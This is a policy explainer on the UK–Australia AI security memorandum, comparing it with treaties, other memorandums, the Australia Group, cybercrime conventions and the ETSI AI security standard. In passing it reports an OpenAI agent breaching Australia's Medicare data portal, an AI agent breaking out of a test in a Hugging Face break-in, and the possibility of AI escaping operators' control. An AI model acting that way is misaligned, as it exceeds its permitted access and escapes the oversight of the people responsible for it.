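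- *Publication* (clause 8). Each side coordinates with the other before releasing information about joint work, and both acknowledge each other's part. Neither should learn about a shared result from the newspapers.

### Money, disputes and leaving

Each side pays its own costs and should not expect the other to spend anything extra (clause 10). Such terms make a memorandum easy to sign, because no minister has to find new money for it, but they also make it easy for either side to postpone joint work. If the British text has the same terms, Britain pays for the hours its experts spend advising Australia and can call them back whenever it has a new model to test at home.

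The two sides settle disputes by talking, and may not take them to any national or international court, tribunal or third party (clause 11). They also state that the memorandum "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations" (clause 12.1), though the legal effect of that wording depends on the law of treaties. If the UK promised test results and never sent them, Australia could complain to the contact point, then to a minister, and eventually share fewer of its own results. The real sanction is the loss of future cooperation, which has value only while each side has results the other wants.

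The memorandum has no end date. Either side can leave by giving at least six months' written notice, and the two then consult about outstanding matters (clause 15). Six months is enough to complete an experiment and bring exchanged staff home. But a department that lost interest could stop the activities listed in clause 2 and remain a participant without giving notice, because the clause lists only things that the two sides may do.

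The Canadian text does not oblige either side to warn the other about an attack or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, and it does not provide for access to companies' models.

### The earlier memorandum on online safety

Two years before their 2026 deal on AI security, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum whose wording shows how the two governments usually draft agreements. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science and technology secretary, and Michelle Rowland, then Australia's communications minister, signed it in London on 20 February 2024. The UK government's *UK-Australia cooperation in online safety and security* (2024) gives the full text. The memorandum covers child safety, scams, encryption, disinformation and many other subjects, and includes AI as one of several new technologies that affect them. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI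 security* describes the 2026 deal as building on the memorandum.

| Matter | Australia–Canada, AI (2026) | UK–Australia, online safety (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two industry departments | Two governments, each represented by a department |
| Deadlines | Contact points in 30 days, workplan in 180 | None |
| Regular review | None set | Annual policy dialogue |
| Sensitive information | No authority to share classified material | "High security standards" for handling it |
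| Costs | Each side bears its own | Not mentioned |
| Disputes | Consultation only, no tribunal | Consultation only, no tribunal |
| Ending | Six months' written notice | Six months' written notice |
| Legal status | Not binding | Not binding, and not an "international agreement" |

Australia used nearly identical clauses on disputes, notice and legal status with Britain in 2024 and with Canada in 2026, and some passages match word for word. The memorandum signed in Canberra very likely has these clauses too. There is no similar basis for guessing what it says about deadlines, costs or classified material.

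The Canadian text sets deadlines that force an early start, but it does not require the two sides to review the workplan once it exists. The annual dialogue in the 2024 memorandum is slower, but somebody has to account for progress every year. In the memorandum, the UK and Australia also undertook to seek a coordinated approach to global technology companies, which the Canadian text does not mention. That could be valuable in AI, where Australia alone is a small customer of the American developers.

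### The Australian institute since the signing

The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025. According to Information Age, a magazine for Australian computing professionals, the institute was to open in 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Failure First, a small research site, puts the budget at A$29.9 million.

Kate Conroy started as the first general manager of Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026, the month the memorandum was signed (ABC News, 2026). The department said then that Conroy's team "is working to establish" the institute. Conroy is a philosopher who previously worked for the Queensland government on the risks of AI in public services. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* adds that Conroy would continue to lead work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force.

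In a July speech, Charlton called the institute "up and running". It had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, and its staff included people who had worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon, a professor and safety researcher, was joining that month to lead its research on safety science. Some British experience had reached Australia through ordinary recruitment, without any staff exchange. Charlton did not name the models, the partners or any results, so the speech is good evidence that testing had started but little evidence of its depth.

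*About us*, by Australia's AI Safety Institute, similarly describes a body that is working but still growing. The institute has its own technical specialists and has memorandums with frontier AI companies. It works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. But parts of the description are in the future tense, such as the statement that the institute "will provide" technical information to regulators. Its remit includes the effects of AI on families, communities and businesses as well as the abilities of frontier models. The British institute has a narrower focus, so the two overlap mainly on frontier models.

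The institute is not a regulator. In July, Charlton defended the government's choice to leave enforcement to existing agencies, such as those for consumer law and medicines, which "already understand their sectors". That same week, Weatherall (2026) responded in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that more ambition was needed.

The government changed course four months later, on 10 November, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate regulator for frontier AI companies, with power to impose significant penalties. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they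 would also have to carry out risk assessments. The government acted because the OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare data portal in June. The government learned of the breach only in September, then commissioned a rapid review and has accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

The Medicare case shows that institutes can share only what they know, whatever arrangement they have. The memorandum did not require OpenAI to warn either institute. The planned law would address that gap in Australia. It could also change the balance of the partnership, because Australia would receive incident reports that British officials have no legal power to demand. Australia's ability to share those reports would depend on the new law's secrecy rules, since even the Canadian memorandum allows exchanges only in accordance with domestic law.

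### Joint work by December 2026

The clearest example of joint work is a research project on *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what people intend. CSIRO leads it, with support from the Australian institute and British partners. The research is on how people can supervise and check capable AI systems when they produce too much output for anyone to read. In July, Charlton expected results before the end of the year.

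The two institutes also support the same research fund, the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs and which has more than £27 million for alignment research. Both the UK institute and Computer Weekly list the Australian institute among the backers. The fund did not come from the memorandum, and it also has money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Canadian bodies that had no part in the signing. Australia also takes part in the International Network's joint tests, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud and cyber-attacks, but it does so as a founding member of the network rather than under the memorandum.

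Neither government seems to have reported a staff exchange or a joint evaluation involving only the two institutes. Six months is a short time for a new body, and the institutes may be exchanging methods without announcing it. The public record so far supports only the claim that the memorandum has given a name and a framework to cooperation that was already partly under way.

### Who is responsible in Britain now

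When Narayan signed the memorandum, the British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide the department's work among other departments, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also describes a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to direct overall AI strategy.

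Narayan was still AI minister in September, when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had helped to build the UK institute, would move from the full-time post of chief technology officer to vice-chair. In October, Narayan and the Cabinet Office jointly announced the renewed partnership with Canada. Australia's institute therefore has the same counterpart and minister as in May, but they are now in a ministry closer to the prime minister.

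The reorganisation put the two memorandums with Australia under different departments. The science and technology department had handled both, but online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Australia had divided the subjects between its communications and industry departments from the start.

The change could matter formally. In 2024 the participants were the two governments, so a new ministry can take over Britain's part without any change to the text. The participants in the Canadian memorandum are the departments. If the Canberra memorandum follows that model, one of its participants ceased to exist within months of signing. Because the memorandum has no legal force, the two sides could either amend it by written consent or carry on with the Cabinet Office in the old department's place.

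## How a memorandum differs from a treaty

Britain and Australia can make legally binding agreements when they want to. In March 2024, a month after signing their memorandum on online safety, they signed a treaty on defence and security. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the treaty formalises their practice of consulting each other on sovereignty and regional security, and sets rules for each country's forces when they operate in the other. The rules for troops need legal force because if, for example, a British soldier causes a fatal car crash in Darwin, lawyers on both sides have to know whose courts can try the case.

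For AI security, the same two governments chose a memorandum. A memorandum and a treaty can look almost alike, but they differ in who examines the text beforehand and in what one side can do if the other breaks a promise.

### The legal test

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the main rules. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith.

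The hardest part of this definition to apply is "governed by international law", because two governments can write down a joint plan without meaning to create legal duties. Lawyers therefore ask what the governments intended. According to Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022), a speaker in the House of Lords read out British guidance that the intention to create legally binding obligations is "the key difference" between a treaty and a memorandum, and that "There is no hybrid". A treaty can still contain clauses too vague to require anything specific.

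### How officials mark the difference

British and Australian officials signal their intention through their choice of words. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, a guidance note from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, lists the Australian terms. *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), by a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British Foreign Office, gives a very similar list.

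| In a treaty | In a memorandum |
|---|---|
| parties | participants |
| shall | will |
| agree | decide, accept |
| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into effect |
| arbitration | amicable resolution |
| Done at Canberra | Signed at Canberra |

Under this code, "The Parties shall report serious incidents within 24 hours" creates a duty, while "The Participants will report serious incidents within 24 hours" records a plan. Most readers would find the two sentences equally firm. Even ministers can mistakenly use treaty language to describe a memorandum. In April 2022 a Home Office minister told the Lords that Britain's asylum memorandum with Rwanda was "an agreement which both parties have agreed to be bound by".

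British and Australian guidance differs on the word "undertaking". The British guidance lists it among the words to avoid in a memorandum, whereas the Australian table lists "undertakings" as a safe substitute for legal obligations. Drafters can remove most of the doubt about a document's legal status by stating that it is not legally binding, and Hill gives several examples of such a statement.

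DFAT also publishes a model memorandum. Its terms on disputes, notice and legal status reappear almost word for word in Australia's AI memorandum with Canada. Before signing any such document, Australian agencies must send it to the department's treaty lawyers, who check it for treaty language. This rule also applied to the Canberra memorandum.

Other countries use the title "memorandum of understanding" differently. McNeill (1994), a lawyer at the US Defense Department, described it as "a well-accepted type of legal instrument", and the United States has signed some memoranda that it regards as binding. Hill notes that some states avoid the title altogether. An institute with a dozen partners therefore can't assume that they all understand the word "memorandum" as the UK does.

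### When signed minutes became a treaty

Courts judge a document by its text rather than its title, as Bahrain learned in the 1990s. Bahrain and Qatar both claimed the Hawar Islands and disagreed about their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia had been mediating for years. In 1987 the two countries agreed through letters to send the whole dispute to the International Court of Justice, but they couldn't agree on how to word the question. On 25 December 1990 their foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, which recorded that Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the parties could go to the Court. The mediation failed, and in July 1991 Qatar went to the Court alone.

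Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought that signing them committed Bahrain to a legally binding agreement. He also pointed out that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory could take effect only after the country passed a law.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the International Court of Justice rejected, by 15 votes to 1, a minister's claim that the minutes he had signed were only a political understanding. The court reasoned that the minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. Intention therefore depends on what the words and circumstances show, not on what a signatory privately thought.

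Bahrain also pointed out that, after the meeting, Qatar had waited six months before asking the United Nations to register the minutes and had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties. The judges held that neither fact could prevail over the text.

The ruling left doubt about what the minutes required. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Case concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), Judge Valticos found them ambiguous, partly because of an Arabic term for "the two parties". If the term meant both countries acting together, Qatar could not sue alone. In 1995 the judges decided by only 10 votes to 5 that they had jurisdiction. They had agreed much more readily that the minutes were binding than on what they meant.

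In a later case, the Court held in 2017 that a document called a memorandum of understanding was a treaty. Kenya and Somalia had signed it in 2009 about their claims to the seabed. The text provided for its own entry into force, and Somalia did not object for almost five years after Kenya registered it with the United Nations.

An AI memorandum on the Canadian pattern would probably not be ruled binding, as the Doha minutes were. Those minutes used the word "agreed" and contained no disclaimer, whereas the Canadian text disclaims any legal effect and rules out courts and tribunals. Less formal papers carry a greater risk. Officials from two institutes might meet to plan a joint test, write "It was agreed that" at the top of the minutes, and list what each side must deliver and by when. If a minister then signs the minutes without showing them to a lawyer, the result may look rather like the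 Doha text.

### What follows from treaty status

If an agreement is a treaty that needs ratification, the British government must lay it before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. Ratification is the formal step by which a state confirms that it will be bound. If the Lords object, the government can still ratify the treaty after explaining why, but the Commons can keep postponing ratification by repeatedly voting against it.

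This power is weak in practice. In *Treaty scrutiny*, Goldsmith (2025) reports that the Commons has never used it and that the Lords have voted against a treaty only once, in January 2024. Goldsmith, a former attorney general, chaired the Lords committee that examines treaties. A memorandum avoids even this process and can take effect on the day ministers sign it.

The Australian government normally presents treaties to Parliament, where a joint committee studies them before they take effect. Memorandums don't go through this process. Byrnes, in *Time to put on the 3-D glasses*, asked whether the committee should also review them, since many of Australia's significant arrangements take this form.

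Treaties also differ from memoranda in how they are made public. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, which publishes them. States adopted a similar rule after the First World War in reaction to secret alliances. An unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they cannot rely on it before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice.

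No such rule covers memorandums, so the British government can choose whether to publish them. It does publish some, including the 2024 memorandum on online safety, so the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties* goes too far in telling lawyers that Britain neither publishes nor registers them. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022) found that Britain had no central collection of memorandums. Australia's treaty lawyers don't keep one either. This helps to explain how ministers could sign the Canberra memorandum in public without its text appearing anywhere.

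Treaties and memoranda differ most when a state breaks its promises. A state that breaches a treaty commits a wrong under international law. It must stop and repair the damage, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. The injured state may respond with *countermeasures*, which means withholding something it would otherwise owe. If a state breaks a memorandum, the other side can do only what it was already free to do, such as cancelling a visit or sharing less. Neither form guarantees a hearing, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

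### Obligation, precision and delegation

Classifying international arrangements only as binding or non-binding leaves out many of the differences between them. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed measuring arrangements on three scales. *Obligation* is how far the rules legally bind the participants. *Precision* is how exactly the rules define what each participant must do. *Delegation* is how much authority the participants give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. An arrangement can score high on one scale and low on the others.

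| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada AI memorandum | None | Low, apart from two deadlines | None |
| Australia Group | None | High | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | High once in force, with exemptions | Low | Low |
| Budapest Convention | High | Fairly high | Low |

Abbott and colleagues did not rate these four arrangements, and the placings here are rough ones based on what each provides.

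#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and manage the risks it poses to all three. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

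The convention's obligations are loose. It states broad principles, such as transparency and accountability, and lets each country choose its methods. A government can apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks through other suitable measures. The convention creates no court, and the parties will review progress at their own conference.

The exemptions matter more for AI security. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence are excluded entirely. A signals intelligence agency that uses a model to find flaws in foreign networks could claim the national security exemption, and a government might try to claim it for an institute's cyber tests. The world's first binding AI treaty therefore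 places few requirements on much of what the Canberra memorandum covers.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was also not in force by the middle of 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and then takes at least three more months to enter into force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the preceding vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Union isn't a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. When Albania became the 21st signatory in June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force. Britain signed on the first day. Australia took part in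 the negotiations but does not appear on the Dutch list.

#### The cybercrime conventions

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is another Council of Europe treaty, and many countries outside Europe have joined it. Its parties must make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into a computer system or damaging data, and must help each other investigate them. Its wording is much more exact than the AI convention's.

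Article 35 requires each party to have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Suppose that police in Sydney trace an attack to a rented server in Manchester. They can call the British contact and ask for the hosting company to preserve its records. The records must then stay intact for at least 60 days, which gives Australia time to request them formally. A party can refuse help that would harm its sovereignty or security, and disputes go to a tribunal only if both sides agree.

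The Canadian AI memorandum also provides for contact points, but it doesn't require anyone to answer at night. The Budapest network, however, exists for criminal investigations. It would be awkward to use for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because the convention's offences require intent, and it is far from clear whose intent would count when an AI agent breaks out of a test.

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, may widen the network. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It also provides for contact points that are always open, and it could bring in countries that stayed out of the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups have objected that its powers to collect electronic evidence could help governments pursue critics.

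#### The Australia Group

The best evidence that a non-binding arrangement can change national law is the Australia Group. In the early 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and it had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments had introduced export controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer that one country refused could try another. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to compare their controls, and the group now has more than 40 members.

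The Australia Group has no treaty. Its members keep common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each government writes these into its own export law. One listed chemical, thiodiglycol, is used in dyes and inks but also to make mustard gas. A British company that exports it without a licence commits a crime. Members also tell each other about refused licences, and are expected to consult before they approve a sale that another member has turned down.

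The arrangement binds companies through national law, although no government has a legal duty to the others to keep that law in place. It helped that the lists were precise enough to copy into legislation and that each member had already decided not to supply a chemical weapons programme. Some of the credit belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has imposed binding duties on its parties since 1997, but the Group had already been working for 12 years by then.

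### Why governments choose memorandums

Speed is the most obvious reason to choose a memorandum over a treaty. Britain ratified the Budapest Convention in 2011, almost ten years after it opened for signature, and Australia joined at the end of 2012. If open-weight models reach today's frontier in four to seven months, a ten-year process can't help with any particular model. But much of that delay came from the need to change domestic law, and a treaty between two willing governments can move faster. Britain signed an asylum treaty with Rwanda in December 2023 and ratified it the following April, even though the government lost the vote in the Lords.

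Memorandums are also easier to change, since the participants can amend them by written consent. Foreign Office guidance, as quoted by the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, recommends them for technical or administrative matters and for detailed provisions that change frequently. It also mentions defence and technology documents that have to be classified. Methods of testing AI models are technical and change frequently, because a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy by the next. Treaties can partly match this flexibility by putting technical detail in an annex with a simpler amendment procedure.

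The people who do the work can often sign a memorandum themselves. The UK government's *Memoranda of understanding (MOU)* includes documents with the space agencies of Algeria and Argentina. Someone signing a treaty normally needs *full powers*, a formal document authorising them to act for the state, unless they are a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. AI institutes know better than diplomats what they can usefully exchange, so it makes sense for them to draft the terms.

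Governments may also promise more when a failure won't put them in breach of the law. A ministry's lawyers might cut a 24-hour reporting deadline from a treaty because one late report would be a violation, but accept it in a memorandum. The Australia Group's detailed lists fit this argument, but the Canadian AI memorandum doesn't, since it is vague despite being non-binding.

### The case against

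The most obvious objection to a memorandum is that nobody can enforce it. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee examined Britain's 2022 asylum memorandum with Rwanda and found that neither the two governments nor the people Britain planned to send there could ensure that Rwanda kept its assurances. The memorandum ruled out referring disputes to any outside body. Britain's Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful in November 2023, and the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty the next month. After a new British government abandoned the scheme, Rwanda used the treaty to begin arbitration against Britain over money it said was due, which it could not have done under the memorandum.

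Enforcement would probably help AI institutes less. If Britain failed to warn Australia about a dangerous model, the damage might occur within days, whereas Qatar's case lasted from 1991 to 2001. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to improve cooperation that depends on experts volunteering what they know. Legal duties have more effect before a breach, when they oblige a government to pass laws, provide money and instruct officials. The Budapest Convention, for example, requires each party to keep a contact point available at all hours.

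Critics in Parliament worry more about scrutiny. In the debate reported in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord Goldsmith complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that ministers choose the form. Lord Hannay said that governments frequently use memorandums to evade the scrutiny procedure. In an earlier debate, reported in Parallel Parliament's *Rwanda* (2023), Lord Kerr accepted that most memorandums are routine but complained that the government refused to agree any criteria for identifying the few that Parliament ought to see.

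The minister who replied in 2026, Baroness Chapman, called non-binding instruments "an incredibly useful diplomatic tool". According to Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2026), she said that they express existing policy and contain nothing particularly contentious. That is true of many memorandums, but the Rwanda one was among the most contentious policies of its time. Chapman also said that ministers can tell Parliament about important instruments in a written statement, though Lord German had already objected in the same debate that "Information is not scrutiny". She admitted that she did not know how many she had personally signed in almost two years at the Foreign Office.

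The UK–Australia memorandum raises smaller issues than asylum, since it appears to give no one new powers over individuals. Even so, parliamentary scrutiny would probably have caused little disruption. The Lords committee wants governments to deposit significant memorandums in Parliament at least 21 sitting days before they take effect. A text signed in late May would have had to wait until about July. Neither government has reported any joint work in those weeks that the wait would have delayed. The governments could have left confidential annexes out of the published version.

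A third complaint is that governments can easily drop a memorandum, but on paper a treaty may be no harder to leave. A country can withdraw from the Budapest Convention about three months after giving notice, while the notice period in the Canadian memorandum is six months. However, a party that stops answering its Budapest contact line without giving notice is in breach, and the other parties can say so, whereas a department can let a memorandum's optional activities lapse without breaching it. Regular public reports on joint work would make such neglect visible, and they don't require a treaty.

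### Matching the form to the promise

A memorandum suits promises that both sides already want to keep and will often need to revise. Institutes benefit directly from exchanging test methods, lending each other staff or comparing scores on the same model, and they soon stop sharing with a partner that contributes nothing. In terms of the interdependent-security example, each side only needs to be confident that the other will do its part.

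When governments want companies to follow a common rule, the Australia Group is a better model than a general memorandum. For example, several countries could agree on a precise definition of a serious AI incident, and each could then put it into national law with its own penalties. Australia could do this through its planned regulator, but Britain would need new legislation first.

A treaty is worth the delay when a government would gain by breaking its promise, or when the promise affects people who have no say in it. A country that agreed to slow its AI companies would be tempted to cheat, so proposals for limits on frontier development usually call for a binding agreement. Sending identifiable users' chat records abroad as evidence for a trial also needs a firm legal basis, because those users must be able to challenge the transfer. But a treaty binds governments only to what it covers,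 so one that exempts national security, as the Council of Europe's does, would not oblige an intelligence agency to share a warning.

Governments can also use both forms together. The Foreign Office guidance mentions memorandums that fill in the details of a treaty. For example, Britain and Australia could sign a short treaty requiring each to warn the other about serious AI incidents, and put the telephone numbers, file formats and test procedures in a memorandum that their institutes update every few months.

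## How a pact differs from a standard and a standards body

A bank card from Sydney fits a cash machine in Leeds because both follow a standard, ISO/IEC 7810, which sets the card's size at 85.60 by 53.98 millimetres. A committee of experts wrote the standard, and banks follow it because a card of another size would be useless abroad, so Britain and Australia did not need a memorandum.

AI security standards are harder to write and check than standards for an object's dimensions, because they mostly describe what people should do. Anyone can check a card's size with a ruler, but deciding whether a developer has tested a model properly takes judgement.

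### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a rulebook. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and Standards Australia. The 2026 edition of the rules, from ISO/IEC (2026), sets out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies on the committee vote on whether to start, and at least four or five offer experts | 12 weeks, or 8 at the shortest |
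| Drafting | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee comments | National bodies comment until the chair finds a consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | National bodies vote on the finished text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

At their default lengths, the votes and the comment period take 38 weeks. The committee spends much of the remaining time drafting and answering comments, since it must respond to every one. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

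According to ISO, people in the working group act as independent experts rather than as national delegates. Countries vote on the draft through their national bodies. To pass the enquiry stage, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only participating members vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft fails despite its 70 percent majority because 30 percent of all votes are negative. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22.5 percent and the draft passes.

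The committee must review a new standard within five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years.

Four organisations matter most for AI security:

- *ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee*, SC 42, dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, as ISO records. The European Commission and the OECD can comment on its drafts but not vote.
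- *ETSI*, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments.
- *CEN and CENELEC*, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. While they prepare a European standard, their national members may not start a competing one, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*.
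- *NIST*, the American standards agency, is part of one government and publishes its own voluntary guidance. Standards committees elsewhere often draw on it.

### How a British code became a European standard

ETSI's standard on securing AI, EN 304 223, began as British policy. In November 2023, the National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government then consulted on a more detailed code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. According to its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80 percent of respondents supported the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83 to 90 percent. The government published the code on 31 January 2025 and said it would submit it to ETSI.

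At ETSI, at least four members must support a proposal before a committee can start work. ETSI's *Standards making process* explains that the committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a full European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national standards organisations, which passes with at least 71 percent of the weighted votes. ETSI published the British material as a technical specification in April 2025, less than three months after the code appeared. The national enquiry and vote ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI adopted the European Standard on the closing day, almost 19 months after the British consultation began.

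ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the British code nearly intact, with the same 13 principles and many provisions that match word for word. It changes "UK consumers" to "consumers", but its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes sense only in the British original. A government that brings a complete draft to a committee can evidently shape the result a great deal. Britain in turn planned to update its code to match the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

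The standard sets duties for *developers*, who create or adapt AI systems, *system operators*, who run them, and *data custodians*, who control the data. Suppose a hospital buys a model to draft letters to patients. The developer must test the model's security before release, publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities, and record where any public training data came from. It must also release *cryptographic hashes*, short codes calculated from the model's files, so that the hospital can check that nobody has altered the files. The hospital, as operator, must run its own tests, log what the system does, and give it no more access to other systems than it needs. Whoever controls the patient records, as data custodian, must make sure that this use is appropriate for such sensitive data.

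Other provisions are only recommendations. Developers and operators *should* use independent security testers, for example, and developers *should* treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The standard sets no score that a model must reach and does not require anyone to tell a government about an incident, which limits its use for international security. It also deals mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers, because ETSI treats AI security as a branch of cyber security, while UK officials use the term more broadly. A model that could take over the Zero Energy network might still conform if its developer had protected and documented it properly.

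Conformity means meeting a standard's requirements. A company can check its own conformity, a customer can inspect a supplier, or an independent auditor can issue a certificate. ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess an AI system against the standard, but according to techUK it was still in development in January 2026. Without an agreed method of assessment, two suppliers can both claim to conform after doing very different amounts of work.

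### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard can gain force through a law, a contract or the rules of international trade.

A law can give a standard legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission reviews each standard that CEN and CENELEC write for the act and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume at the outset that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law.

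EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of these standards to be ready. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption also requires a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. ETSI's security standard has no such link to the act so far. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis.

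A buyer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. If a hospital does this, a developer that fails to follow the standard is in breach of contract. Under ETSI's text, a developer or operator that uses an outside provider must investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the standard too. If a few large buyers require this, their suppliers may require it of their own suppliers, including some in countries whose governments took no part in the vote. A small customer has much less leverage over a frontier AI company.

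The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The European Union once allowed traders to sell only one species of fish as "sardines". Peru, which exported another species, challenged the rule and won in 2002, relying on an international food standard that allowed names such as "Pacific sardines". A country that imposed its own AI security rules in place of an ISO/IEC standard could face a similar challenge, though it could argue that the standard did not give enough protection. The threat is weaker now because the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019.

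### The differences from a pact

| Matter | Memorandum between AI institutes | ETSI's AI security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Two governments or ministries | ETSI's members draft it, and national standards organisations vote |
| What they produce | A framework for joint work, then research and test results | 13 principles divided into detailed provisions |
| Who is meant to act on it | The two institutes | Any organisation that builds or runs an AI system or controls its data |
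| Time needed | Can take effect on signature, after talks of unknown length | Almost 19 months from consultation to adoption |
| Who may see the result | Whoever the two sides choose | Anyone, free of charge |

A company cannot join the UK–Australia memorandum, but it can join ETSI and help draft a standard that it will later have to meet. Committees need companies' expertise, since few outsiders know how a developer trains and stores a model. But companies may weaken rules that would cost them money. National votes partly guard against this for European Standards, but technical specifications are not put to a national vote.

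Public access also varies. ETSI publishes its standards for free, while ISO charges for most of its standards. Members of both organisations see drafts and discussions that the public doesn't. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the work on AI Act standards. Anyone can still read the finished ETSI text, unlike the Canberra memorandum.

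Under a pact, two institutes can privately discuss a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, even if it is too risky to publish in a standard that attackers could read.

British and Australian officials keep the word "shall" out of memorandums, but in a standard it marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform. Making that claim is voluntary. ETSI's drafting rules ban "must" except in direct quotations.

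### Where pacts and standards meet

In October 2026, Britain and Canada made standards the first of three priorities in their renewed partnership, alongside information-sharing and technical cooperation. The Cabinet Office said the two countries would work on "interoperable standards" for AI security and look for areas where common international standards would be useful.

Interoperable standards can differ as long as each country can recognise work a company has done to meet the other's standard. Suppose a Canadian standard requires an independent security test, while a British one requires the same test and a plan for recovering from an attack. If Britain accepted the Canadian test result, a Canadian company would only have to add the recovery plan. With a common standard, a single assessment would cover both countries. The announcement gave no deadline for either kind of standard and named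 no standards body.

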